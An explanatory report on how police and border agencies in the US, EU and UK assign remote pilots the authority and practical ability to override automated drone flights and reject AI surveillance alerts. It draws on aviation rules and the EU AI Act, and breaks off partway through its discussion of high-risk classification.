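# Can remote pilots intervene in AI-assisted police and border drone missions?

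## Drone missions, their crews and the work given to AI

Police forces and border agencies fly drones, aircraft with nobody on board, to look at places their officers have not reached yet. A remote pilot on the ground is responsible for each flight. The pilot steers the drone or monitors its automatic flight, and can change its course. Depending on the model, software can launch the drone from a box on a roof, fly it to an address, steer it round a tree and keep its camera on a person who is walking away, while the pilot watches a screen some miles off.

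*Formal authority* is the power to intervene that law, policy or a flight approval gives a person. *Intervention capacity* is the person's actual ability to notice an error, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. People usually say that the pilot can step in if the software makes a mistake, without distinguishing between the two. A pilot can have plenty of authority and almost no capacity, for instance when video delay means the drone reaches a crane before the pilot sees it. Capacity depends heavily on who does what during a mission, which differs more between police and border work than their shared use of drones might suggest.

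### A police drone answers an emergency call

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a police force sends a drone, usually from a rooftop dock, to an emergency call before officers arrive. The police department of Chula Vista, California, pioneered the practice in 2018. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, US programmes received only about 50 approvals in the following six years, then more than 1,000 within six months after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) simplified its process in May 2025. The article is enthusiastic throughout and is part of a series sponsored by Flock, a police technology vendor. The growth in approvals is why the pilot's role now matters to so many departments.

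Dallas started one of the newer programmes on 20 May 2026, with eight docks on fire station roofs. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* draws largely on the programme's director, Sergeant Yancy Graves. Each drone covers a two-mile radius. The pilots are experienced police officers who work in the department's real-time crime center, where staff follow cameras and other live data. By the time of the article, they had flown 2,083 missions, about 27 a day between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m., or one launch roughly every 22 minutes.

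A mission begins with a phone call. A dispatcher, who handles emergency calls and assigns units to them, adds notes to the computer-aided dispatch system. Drone pilots read the notes as they come in and decide whether to launch. In Dallas, pilots send a drone to nearly every vehicle collision in range and use their experience and intuition to decide on other calls. But Police1 reports that many agencies are moving to automatic dispatch, in which selected 911 calls trigger a drone launch without a pilot choosing them.

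*Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety*, by Sheh, Harriss and Geappen, describes a typical first-responder system in which the drone leaves its dock and later lands on it without anyone touching it. The operator supplies a point to fly to, and the software works out how to get there. Two of the paper's three authors work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On the Dallas call that opens the Police1 article, the drone climbed to 400 feet and flew in a straight line to the address. Dallas pilots give a radio update while the drone is on its way.

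Several layers of software sit between the pilot's commands and the motors. On nearly every public-safety drone, a controller turns an instruction such as "fly forward" into motor speeds and corrects for wind and wear. More recent models add a layer that detects obstacles and overrides the pilot's commanded direction to stop the drone or steer it around them. This is mostly justified, because the pilot may be watching delayed video.

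In Dallas, pilots do the searching once the drone is overhead. After a caller reported an angry man waving a gun, a pilot looked at the video and radioed that the man had a cellphone in his right hand and nothing in the other. The patrol officers turned off their lights and sirens. Another pilot used a thermal camera to search for a man who had threatened to jump from a parking garage, and worked out that a warm shape was him. Two cars went to the call, where fifteen might have.

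Software can take over more of the work when a drone follows a person. Sheh and colleagues describe drones that use their own cameras to track and follow an object after the operator has designated it. If the object passes behind something, the software has to decide how to find it again. At the end of the flight the drone returns to its dock, also with varying degrees of automation. Some models can pick a different landing place when the ground looks unsuitable, weighing the risk of landing on a bad surface against the risk of running out of battery, and may override the operator to do so.

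Graves says drone pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." He means decisions about the police response. The officers on the ground decide how to approach, and on a larger scene an incident commander, who is in charge of the whole response, decides where people and equipment go. Both can talk to the pilot. At one tactical scene, officers asked for a closer look, and the pilot flew low enough to see through an upper-floor window. Patrol officers can also open a link to the pilot's video and question what they hear on the radio, if they are able to operate and watch a screen while driving.

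The pilot still makes many decisions, choosing which call to answer, operating both the camera and the aircraft, and describing what the camera shows to armed officers who will act on that description. To qualify as pilots, Dallas officers need the FAA's Part 107 certificate for small drones and a 40-hour field course, followed by a two-day course on docked drones and several days beside an experienced pilot.

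### A border search, from the air and from a truck

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs two separate drone operations. Its Air and Marine Operations branch flies the MQ-9, a large aircraft that began as a military drone, while Border Patrol agents fly small quadcopters, according to chairman Michael Guest in the record of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Exploring the Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Across the DHS Enterprise* (2025). The pilots' qualifications also differ. CBP told DroneLife, a drone news site, that its pilots hold an ordinary pilot's licence and complete law enforcement and aviation training. The quadcopter pilots start as agents, then attend ground school, earn Part 107 certification and take a course on each model they fly.

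In CBP's (2013) concept of operations for its MQ-9 fleet, a ground station controls the aircraft at takeoff, and the agency plans the mission in advance but can change it in flight. The crew is larger than in Dallas. The Cato Institute, a think tank that wants CBP to wind the programme down, lists a pilot, a sensor operator and a radar operator, who report suspected crossings to the Border Patrol.

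The clearest account of such a search is palabra's *MQ-9 Predator Drones Hunt Migrants at the Border*, whose reporter watched one at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. The pilot and a camera operator worked in one converted shipping container, and two analysts worked in another on the far side of the base. They were looking for two adults and a child in nine square miles of scrub. A radar system called VaDER put coloured dots on whatever moved. The crew had already identified three Border Patrol agents, three cows and two horses when an analyst recognised the people they were looking for. He dropped a pin on them, and the software began to trace their path in blue.

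After that, the crew worked mostly by voice. The analyst and the camera operator radioed directions to agents on motorcycles, who caught a woman and her child. The pilot suggested where to look for the third person, and the camera operator panned south until he found a man running. The camera operator then guided a helicopter down by voice beside the bush where the man was hiding, switching to infrared to check that he was still there. Agents made every arrest. The pilot turned the aircraft back along the border to look for others.

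In this search, the software detected movement and recorded where it went. Four people at the screens interpreted what it found, so each had some chance of catching another's mistake. The Dallas pilot talks to officers by radio, but they hear the pilot's conclusion before they see the scene.

Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, divides the work differently because it buys surveillance flights as a service. Airbus (2026) runs one such service over the central and eastern Mediterranean with the Heron 1, a long-endurance drone that flies from Malta and Crete. An earlier Frontex tender, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2019), requires the contractor to supply a certified pilot and a mission crew who "detect, track, identify and report" objects of interest, with a mission chief to coordinate the pilot and the sensor operator. Frontex and the contractor's representative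 review the flights weekly. During a flight, an officer in a coordination centre can send the crew a new search area, and a liaison officer from that centre joins the crew at the ground station. The person who decides what to look for may therefore work for a public agency while the pilot works for a company.

At the altitude where these aircraft fly, the main obstacles are other aircraft, and the contractor has to arrange clearance with air traffic control. The aircraft must be able to fly for at least 20 hours. Their radar must automatically track at least 1,000 targets and direct the camera towards them. No crew can examine 1,000 tracks with one camera, so the radar's output influences where the crew looks before anyone identifies a boat.

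Small patrol drones fly much shorter missions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Border Patrol* describes a mission in which a surveillance tower picks up movement, the dispatch centre monitoring it alerts agents, and the agents launch a drone to see what is there before deciding what to do. The same person may be pilot, analyst and arresting officer within half an hour. CBP counted 23,952 such flights and 9,620 flight hours in fiscal year 2025 up to June, an average of 24 minutes per flight. In Skydio's *How U.S. Border Patrol is improving safety with security drones*, a CBP official put the fleet at about 500 small drones, with about 2,000 trained operators.

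Keith Haynes, a former CBP employee who now works for the drone maker Skydio, told the magazine that automatic obstacle avoidance lets the operator concentrate on the mission rather than on flying. After a trial with two drones on an Italian patrol ship, Frontex's deputy executive director also praised a system that let people focus "not on running the drone but on the mission" (Frontex, 2026). This is a real benefit, but it also means that, by design, the pilot gives less attention to the flight, so someone has to ask what happens when the pilot needs to focus on flying again.

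### What learns and what only follows a rule

Vendors tend to call all of this software AI. For judging a pilot's chances, a narrower distinction is more useful.

Conventional automation follows instructions that an engineer or operator has fixed beforehand. The simplest examples are preset routes, orbits and grid patterns. An early return-to-home function makes the drone climb to a set height and fly straight to its take-off point. Sheh and colleagues note that grid and orbit features will generally stop if they meet strong wind or an obstacle that the lower layers cannot handle. A pilot who knows the rule can foresee the failure. For example, a drone set to return at 100 feet could hit a 150-foot mast on the way home.

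Machine learning covers systems whose behaviour depends on data. In its most common current form, deep learning, engineers fit a very large set of equations to examples until the outputs are good enough. Visual navigation, which uses camera images to work out where the drone is and what lies in its way, often uses it. So does object detection, which draws a box on the video and labels it "person" or "vehicle". These systems have no written rule for the pilot to check. A detector may handle trees well and miss a thin cable, and neither the pilot nor the manufacturer can necessarily explain why. Sheh and colleagues add that these systems vary in how far engineers can repair an error and confirm that the repair has not caused another.

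The same feature may use AI on one drone and simpler automation on another. A return-to-home button may start a fixed climb and a straight flight on one drone, and a search for a safe path through a 3D map on another. Automatic detection doesn't always involve machine learning either. A moving-target radar can detect a walking person, or just as readily a cow, from the shift in frequency of its echo.

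Loose use of the term "AI" makes it harder to tell what work the software does. Axios' *Cops, cartels and the new drone wars on the border* (2025) mentions the "AI-enhanced quadcopters" of Cochise County, Arizona, but then lists their thermal imaging, which is a camera technology rather than AI. In Inside Unmanned Systems, a vice-president of the manufacturer ZenaTech says that algorithms can recognise an armed person approaching the border and rate the threat. A CBP spokesperson says more cautiously in the same article that AI "could automate the detection and tracking of items of interest". Police1 likewise describes weapon detection and the recognition of suspicious behaviour as future capabilities. The agencies' caution probably deserves more weight than the sales claims, although this market can change considerably in a year and some departments may have moved ahead since.

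Following a person is harder to classify. Haynes called it the future for the border, but Sheh and colleagues had already described it as increasingly common on public-safety drones. Haynes may have meant only border operations, since consumer drones have offered some version of it for years. For any particular drone, it is more sensible to ask about each function separately than to rely on the label.

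The word "autonomous" has more than one meaning. Sheh and colleagues use it for software that adapts to the unexpected and carries on with its task. EU and UK drone law reserves "autonomous operation" for a flight in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. *Automated flight* is the safer term for everything described so far, because software steers by fixed or learned rules and a remote pilot can still intervene.

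### Two kinds of error, and where the person stands

A *flight error* is a fault in where or how the drone flies, such as a collision course or a departure from the approved area. A *surveillance error* is a fault in what the mission observes or reports, such as following the wrong person or misidentifying an object. Braking or climbing may correct a flight error, but if a surveillance error has already gone out over the radio, the pilot has to reach the officers who heard it and persuade them to disregard it.

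They also look different on the screen. A drone that follows the wrong person can still fly normally, with a strong signal and a steady picture, so the pilot gets no warning from the aircraft.

Discussions of human control often distinguish a person *in the loop*, who must approve each action before it happens, from a person *on the loop*, who supervises the software as it acts and may stop it. These labels suit single functions better than whole missions. A Dallas pilot is in the loop for the launch, because no drone takes off until the pilot picks the call. The pilot is on the loop when the drone flies itself to the point the pilot has chosen. Automatic dispatch would put the pilot on the loop for the launch as well. At Fort Huachuca the analyst was in the loop when he chose whom to pin, and on the loop while the software drew the trail. Obstacle avoidance fits neither label very well,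 because the human gives the command and the software may block it.

A person on the loop has to notice problems without being prompted, because the drone acts without waiting for approval and continues until someone intervenes.

### The red jacket

In a hypothetical example, a shopkeeper reports a robbery and says that the robber ran off in a red jacket. A drone leaves its dock and flies itself to the address while one remote pilot monitors it. Two streets away, the software marks a person in a red jacket, and the drone begins to follow. The pilot lets it continue and radios the person's direction to the officers driving there.

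The person walks under a railway bridge. Someone in a red jacket comes out on the other side, and the drone follows them. If this is a different person, the drone is following the wrong target, which is a surveillance error, and the officers are getting directions to a stranger. Suppose the new path also leads towards a construction crane that the obstacle detector has missed. This is a flight error, and the pilot has much less time to correct it. The pilot has formal authority to take over the flight, and can tell the officers that the identification is in doubt. Whether the pilot manages to do either depends on how many seconds there are, what the screen shows, and what else the pilot is doing.

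In the border variant, an analyst marks a group of people walking at night, and the tracking software switches to a second group that crosses their path. Agents on the ground close in on the wrong people, even though the aircraft is where its pilot wants it.

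## Establish who may override the flight

The pilot in the red jacket example has formal authority under some rule or approval, but nobody can tell which one by looking at the control room. Two US police departments may fly the same drone from the same kind of dock, one under the ordinary rules for small drones and the other under a permission it obtained from the regulator for its programme.

An assessor starts with the paperwork for one flight. The approval shows which rules applied, the department's operations manual should show how the pilot's role is assigned, and the flight log should show who held that role at a given minute. The log matters most when one person hands the role to another, for example when a shift ends with a drone still in the air, or when an officer at the scene takes over from a pilot at headquarters. It also helps to list everyone whose equipment can send the drone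 a command, because the list may include a vendor's technician who has no authority to do so and leave out a supervisor who has the authority but no equipment to send commands.

### A single pilot under Part 107

Part 107 is the set of US federal rules for civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds, and police departments may choose to fly under it. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* (2016) requires each flight to have a *remote pilot in command*, the US term for the remote pilot who has final authority over, and responsibility for, a flight. This pilot must be designated before or during the flight. The pilot must make sure that the flight obeys the rules and that the drone will not put people or property in undue danger if control fails for any reason. The pilot must also "have the ability to direct" the drone so that it stays within the rules.

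The pilot's final authority matters in an organisation that runs on rank. On a Part 107 flight, the Dallas pilot could have refused when officers asked for a closer look, and the rule gives an incident commander no power to overrule that refusal. A senior officer could still replace the pilot, since the rule allows a new pilot to be designated during the flight, but the replacement would also take on the responsibility.

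Under section 107.19, the pilot only has to be able to keep the drone within the aviation rules. A drone that follows the wrong person in a red jacket breaks none of those rules if it stays at a legal height and clear of other aircraft. Compliance with the section is therefore some evidence that a pilot can correct flight errors, but almost none that the pilot can correct surveillance errors.

The FAA's guidance on automated flight is a little more specific. In the version on Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*, the pilot must be able to change the route or altitude, or order the drone to land immediately. The guidance also allows for the drone losing its control link and continuing the programmed mission or returning home. The pilot therefore needs a working means of intervention, but it need not work at every moment. The guidance calls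 such flights "autonomous operations", a term that has a different meaning in European law, so anyone comparing American and European manuals should check what it covers in each.

The person at the controls may not be in command. Under section 107.12, someone without a certificate may handle the controls if a remote pilot in command supervises directly and can take over at once. According to Rupprecht Law, one acceptable way to take over is a command that puts the drone into a preset safe mode, such as a hover, a holding pattern or a return home. Near the crane, a hover might be what the pilot needs, but the crane could be in the way of a return home.

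Section 107.35 also bars anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit. It can also waive the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight, which matters to any department that flies from rooftop docks. But it cannot waive section 107.19, so a department with other waivers must still name one person with the final say over each drone.

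### The separate route for public aircraft

A government agency doesn't have to use Part 107, and CBP's MQ-9 is far too heavy to qualify for it. When an agency flies an aircraft for a governmental function, such as law enforcement or search and rescue, federal law treats it as a public aircraft. The agency can then fly under Part 91, the general operating rules for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, with a *certificate of waiver or authorization* (COA), in which the FAA sets conditions for that agency. According to Commercial UAV News' *Part 108 Gig Economy Drone Services*, the US has more than 1,900 public-safety drone programmes, many of which rely on COAs and the public-aircraft route.

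Section 91.3 still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft's operation and the final authority over it, in nearly the same words as section 107.19. The larger difference is that on the public-aircraft route the agency itself decides who is qualified to fly, so the standard is in its own manual. The Dallas pilots' Part 107 certificates alone do not show which route their flights take, because an agency with a COA can adopt the same certificate as its internal standard.

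An assessor can also use the COA to find out what happens when nobody can override the flight. *Lost link* is the loss of the radio or network connection through which the pilot commands the drone. The FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* requires a COA to include lost link procedures, which vary with the type of drone. It also requires that air traffic controllers have this information in its simplest form so that they can work out what the aircraft will do. During lost link, the pilot in command still has authority over the flight but cannot use it. Whoever chose the procedure effectively decided beforehand what the drone would do, so that person's name may be worth recording too.

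### Part 108 would divide the pilot's job

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a further set of rules for routine flight beyond the remote pilot's visual line of sight (*BVLOS*). The proposal has no remote pilot in command. The company or agency operating the drones would take over much of the responsibility, and two people would divide the rest.

Under the proposed Part 108, an *operations supervisor* would have the authority to override a flight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* makes this person responsible for overall safety and security, including training staff and keeping each aircraft within its limits. *Part 108 Explained*, by the training company Pilot Institute, quotes the proposed wording, which makes the supervisor the "final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". Section 107.19 has similar wording but covers a single aircraft. The supervisor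 does not normally deal with any drone directly. One kind of permit in the proposal would let an operator have up to 25 aircraft, and the supervisor would have final authority over all of them.

A *flight coordinator* would oversee aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe, according to the FAA. Neither coordinators nor the supervisor would need an FAA pilot certificate. According to the Pilot Institute, coordinators would instead need five hours' experience on the particular make and model, and another five every 12 months to stay current.

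It is less clear when an operation must have a coordinator. The FAA presents both the supervisor and the coordinator as requirements, under a heading about certified operators, the group with larger fleets or riskier flights. In *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the proposal as requiring a supervisor but letting the operator designate coordinators "as needed". If the law firm is right, some flights could take place with a responsible supervisor but nobody assigned to watch them.

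It is even less clear which commands the coordinator could give. The proposal relies on what it calls simplified user interaction, which the Pilot Institute describes as limiting the coordinator's access to the aircraft and reducing the need to keep a human pilot in the loop. The drone would have to stay stable by itself in normal and abnormal conditions. A coordinator might therefore be able to stop a flight but not steer the drone around a crane. The manufacturer would have to publish operating instructions and a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, so its manual is a better guide to what the coordinator can do than the job title.

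In the red jacket mission, a Part 107 pilot who sees the crane has both the authority and the controls to respond. Under Part 108, the coordinator sees the crane, but the supervisor with final authority may be unavailable. The FAA's description suggests that a coordinator could act without asking first, and an operator would be foolish to arrange it otherwise. The manual should state this, along with what happens if the supervisor orders a flight to continue and the coordinator thinks it unsafe. Operators would also have to keep the names of the personnel they designated for each flight, which would help an investigator afterwards.

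It is unclear how much of this would apply to police. The FAA includes public safety among the "civic interest" operations that the rule would allow. The Pilot Institute says that a civic-interest permit requires a government contract and is not meant to replace the COAs that public agencies now use. The permit therefore seems to suit a company that flies for a police department better than a department that flies its own drones. The proposal would more directly affect departments that rely on Part 107, because it would end BVLOS waivers under that part.

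On 3 December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July, with a statutory deadline of 7 December. The FAA had reopened public comment in January on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves electronically visible to each other, neither of which concerns who commands the drone. The Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, told an industry audience that what is already public is "very much what's coming", as reported in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The two new roles will therefore probably survive, but an agency should wait for the final rule before rewriting its manual. It will also need to check a separate final rule on security, which the Transportation Security Administration is expected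 to issue, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).

### The EU defines a remote pilot, then excludes the police

Article 3 of Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety, defines a remote pilot as a natural person responsible for conducting the flight safely. The pilot does this either by operating the controls by hand or, when the drone flies automatically, by monitoring its course and "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time".

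Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which contains the operating rules for drones, defines an *autonomous operation* as one conducted "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The two definitions leave no category between autonomous and remotely piloted, so a flight is remotely piloted for as long as somebody can still change its course, however much the software does.

Under European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance, a phase of flight does not count as an autonomous operation if the pilot loses the ability to intervene because the connection has failed or an emergency procedure has begun. This covers a drone that flies itself home after losing its link. The rule is sensible, because otherwise every patch of poor reception would change the flight's legal classification. It also means that European law can class a flight as remotely piloted even while the pilot cannot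 intervene.

Article 2(3) of Regulation 2018/1139 excludes aircraft while they carry out police, border control, military, customs, search and rescue, firefighting, coastguard or similar work in the public interest, under the control and responsibility of a member state. The exclusion can also cover a contractor working on behalf of a public authority. Member states must still ensure that these flights pay due regard to the regulation's safety objectives, and under Article 2(6) a state may choose to apply parts of the regulation to some or all of them.

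The EU definition of a remote pilot may therefore have no direct force on the flight under assessment. Which rules apply instead depends on the country. In Germany, section 21k of the air traffic order, the *Luftverkehrs-Ordnung*, exempts drone flights by public authorities and organisations with security tasks from permissions that other operators need. It doesn't settle who in a police force may override a flight, so an assessor would look to the force's service rules and whatever training standard it has adopted. Many forces may well use the EU definition because their pilots already know it, but they would do so as a matter of policy, which a police chief can change more easily than a regulation.

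It is less clear whether the exclusion covers Frontex flights. The exclusion refers to the control and responsibility of a member state, whereas Frontex is an EU agency that hires a company whose drone takes off from Malta or Crete. Whether a given flight is excluded probably depends on the arrangement between the agency, the contractor and the host country. The Frontex tender divides the roles but does not establish whose decision prevails if the mission chief wants another pass and the pilot wants to return to base, so the contract and the flight approval should establish this.

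### The Law Commission wants to keep one line

The United Kingdom kept the EU definitions when it left the Union, and it asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, whether they still work. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends keeping the definition of a remote pilot. The Commission accepts that this makes it hard for an operation to count as autonomous and easy for it to count as remotely piloted. A responsible person who intervenes at any point in the flight is a remote pilot, and so is a person who only watches an automated flight but can change its course at any time.

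Some people the Commission consulted wanted a new role of "flight supervisor" for someone who oversees several automated aircraft and steps in only when needed. The Commission declined to create one. The present definition of a pilot already covers such a person, who can override the system, and it fits the international aviation treaty on which national rules rest. There is also too little experience to distinguish a supervisor's role from a pilot's. American regulators responded to much the same trend towards automation by proposing two new roles. The Pilot Institute quotes their reasoning that, as drones become more autonomous, the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease". The Commission sees the same decline as a reason to keep the title of pilot, since somebody has to remain responsible as the software does more.

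It also recommends that references to a "pilot" or "pilot-in-command" in the UK's main air navigation law should include remote pilots. Without this change, a remote pilot might escape a duty because the drafters had pictured only somebody in a cockpit.

Police forces are already approaching *multi-drone operations*, in which one remote pilot is responsible for several drones in the air at the same time. No UK law specifically forbids this outside the lowest-risk category of flights, but none clearly provides for it either. The Commission recommends that, if the regulator allows such operations, the regulations should make clear that one remote pilot can serve as the pilot of several aircraft at once. It leaves the safety case to the Civil Aviation Authority and hopes that legal certainty will encourage trials, which would supply the missing evidence.

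The other recommendation deals with a flight that switches between a remote pilot and software that nobody can interfere with. The operating regulation does not address this, and the Commission found very little discussion of it among regulators or in the industry. It does not recommend permitting such switches now, partly because the human factors are outside its expertise. If the government does permit them, the Commission wants rules on the conditions for a transfer and on who is legally responsible before, during and after it. The transfer itself is the difficult part. If the software hands back control two seconds before the drone reaches the crane, a rule can make either the pilot or the operator responsible for those two seconds, but the pilot will have too little time to react either way.

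The Law Commission published its final report on 20 May 2026. Its *Aviation autonomy* project page confirms the date, although one passage of the summary still gives 14 April. The government was to give an interim response within six months, by 20 November, and a full response within a year. No interim response appears to have been published so far, and the recommendations have not changed the law.

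They would not settle the position of the police either, because the UK kept the exclusion for state flights in its version of the basic regulation. In practice, police forces commonly fly with authorisations from the Civil Aviation Authority, so the document to ask for is the particular force's authorisation.

### Responsible, but able to do what?

The legal researcher Samar Abbas Nawaz thinks these definitions are part of the problem. In *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, Nawaz (2024) objects to treating a drone as either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. He would treat autonomy as a spectrum, which would match how the technology works and fit better with the EU's approach to AI. In *Towards regulating human oversight*, Nawaz (2025) called the definition of "remote pilot" problematic, the treatment of autonomous operations paradoxical and the design rules inadequate for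 human oversight.

The definition requires a remote pilot to monitor the flight and remain able to intervene, but it does not say how closely the person must watch, how quickly a command must take effect or what else the person may be doing. Someone who glances at a map every half minute and has a working "land" button could arguably qualify. The wording is also odd, because the remote pilot of an automated flight is by definition able to intervene, yet an autonomous operation is defined as one in which "the remote pilot" cannot intervene.

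In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the reputation of the technology, because after an accident people blame the nearest human being, even one who had little control over what happened. Two of her cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light helped to confuse the operators, and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and left the crew with an aircraft they did not understand. She argues that public accounts of both accidents dwelt on human error and paid less attention to the system that had put people in that position.

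The Law Commission answers such worries by arguing that a clear dividing line makes responsibility and accountability clear for every aspect of the flight. This is a strong argument against using Nawaz's spectrum to decide who is responsible, though a spectrum may be a good way to set safety requirements. Suppose "able to intervene" meant able to intervene successfully, given the video delay and the distance to the crane. The same flight might then be remotely piloted over a park and autonomous beside a building site, and responsibility would pass from pilot to operator and back without anybody noticing. Nobody could say before take-off who would be responsible for what.

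The answer works less well against Elish, who argues that blame falls on the wrong person, not that it falls on no one. A clear line can make that person easier to blame. If the drone hits the crane before the crane appears on the pilot's screen, the pilot was still the remote pilot, had a working button and failed to press it. An inquiry that stops there holds the pilot accountable and gives the department no reason to fix its video delay.

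The Commission's position still has some merit. A pilot with final authority can refuse a flight, and section 107.19 in effect requires that judgement by making the pilot responsible for hazards after a loss of control. A pilot who knows that the drone outruns its video and launches anyway is not simply a scapegoat. But this defence holds only if the pilot had a chance to refuse. Automatic dispatch removes that chance at launch, and a pilot who handles a call every 22 minutes may not feel free to refuse very often.

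Compensation rules reduce the problem for some accidents. The Law Commission explains that UK aviation law makes the operator pay for injury or damage to third parties even when the operator was not at fault, so the crane's owner would not have to prove that the pilot was careless. The pilot could still face discipline or prosecution. Because the rule concerns damage from aircraft, it probably would not compensate the stranger in the second red jacket, whom armed officers have stopped because of a surveillance error.

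The American proposal partly answers Elish's objection, since it moves responsibility towards the organisation that buys the drones, sets the staffing and writes the procedures. It does so by giving final authority to someone other than the person at the screen, which could add a delay before an intervention.

On balance, the Commission is right to keep its line for deciding who is responsible for a flight. But that decision does not establish whether the person could intervene, because "remote pilot" is a legal status that someone can hold throughout a flight even when nobody could have saved it.

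| Jurisdiction and route | Responsible person | Required ability to intervene | Does it cover police and border flights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | Must be able to direct the drone so that it obeys the rules; in automated flight, must be able to change route or altitude, or order a landing | Yes, if the agency chooses this route and the drone weighs under 55 pounds |
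| US, Part 91 public aircraft | Pilot in command, whom the agency itself qualifies | The COA sets the conditions and must include lost-link procedures | Yes; many police programmes and CBP's MQ-9 use it |
| US, proposed Part 108 (not final on 3 December 2026) | Operations supervisor has final authority; flight coordinator oversees the aircraft | Coordinator intervenes if necessary for safety; the available commands depend on the drone | Partly; public safety counts as civic interest, but the permits would not replace COAs |
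| EU, Regulations 2018/1139 and 2019/947 | Remote pilot | Must remain able to intervene and change the course at any time | No, unless the member state opts in; otherwise national rules apply |
| UK, current law | Remote pilot; the Law Commission would keep the definition | Same as in the EU | The basic regulation excludes state flights; check the force's own authorisation |

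## Establish who may reject what the AI reports

Besides authority over the flight, somebody needs the power to discard a mistaken AI alert, end the tracking of a person or call back the officers. Aviation law doesn't assign these powers. A police force or border agency has to assign them in its own policies and orders, but it may never have written down who holds them.

### Follow one alert from the screen to the street

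An assessor can trace a single alert and ask who could have rejected it at each handover. In Dallas there are few handovers, because the pilot radios a description straight to the officers. Sergeant Graves's remark that pilots only give information leaves unclear whether a pilot who starts to doubt an identification already sent can cancel it, or can only report the doubt and hope that the officers give it enough weight.

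The Frontex arrangement puts more people between the screen and the response. The contractor's sensor operator can presumably drop a track that is wrong. Once the report reaches the coordination centre, the contractor can still correct it but probably cannot recall a patrol boat sent in response. The weekly review of flights might reveal a pattern of false reports, but several days too late to help the people on any particular boat.

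Police work is moving towards longer chains too. *The Existing and Emergent State of UAV/RPAS/Drones Surveillance Capacities and Law Enforcement* (Thompson, 2025), a review for Ontario's privacy commissioner, describes live annotations that let an operator highlight an object and share the mark with the team. Thompson also expects ranking officers in command centres to get augmented displays of the scene. A shared mark is harder to take back than a remark on the radio, because it stays on other people's screens. A commander who sees the same mark as the pilot may overrule the pilot's doubt without having seen what caused it.

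A sensible policy would let anyone who handles an alert withdraw it, and require a commander's decision to reinstate it. After a withdrawal, the drone can keep its camera on the person while the officers hold back and someone takes a second look. This reduces the risk that a nervous pilot lets an armed robber escape by withdrawing a correct alert.

### What the EU expects of the maker and the user

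The EU's AI Act covers this kind of authority in more detail than the aviation rules do. Article 14 requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as *high-risk* to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

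Anyone who may reject the AI's reports must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. Some of a drone's limits come from its camera. Thompson says Ontario police drones can detect a person at around 2.5 kilometres, but can positively identify someone only within 457 metres in theory and about 289 metres in practice. An operator who knows these ranges should distrust any claim that a person 800 metres away is still the robber.

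The second item requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. This is a weak requirement. A manufacturer might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but a pilot who knows about automation bias may still have no time to check the picture.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the software draws a box round a person in a red jacket and prints "92%" beside it. The number could be the software's confidence that the object is a person, or that it is the same person as before the railway bridge. Only the second would be relevant to the robbery, and even then the software could have picked the wrong person at the start.

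The fourth ability is the most relevant here. The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A force therefore couldn't satisfy Article 14 by having a committee review bad alerts at the end of the month. But the article deals with the system's output, and reversing a mark on a screen doesn't withdraw directions the pilot has already radioed to a patrol car.

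Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. If a tracker steers the drone, stopping it needs to leave the aircraft under control. The pilot may also want to end the tracking without ending the flight, so they can still use the drone to look for the right person.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty on a police force or border agency. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A pilot who has a working reject button but is under standing orders never to contradict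 the command centre doesn't have that authority.

The deploying agency may organise its own staff, so the overseer need not be the remote pilot. The agency could choose the analyst, or divide the work between two people, but it should be able to name who was responsible on a given shift. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless another law says otherwise, and these may show how long a mistaken mark stayed up before someone removed it. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system.

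### The red jacket may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules

All of this applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including some in biometrics, law enforcement and border control. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification on 19 May 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. It also illustrates the categories with examples on its AI Act website, but these aren't law. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

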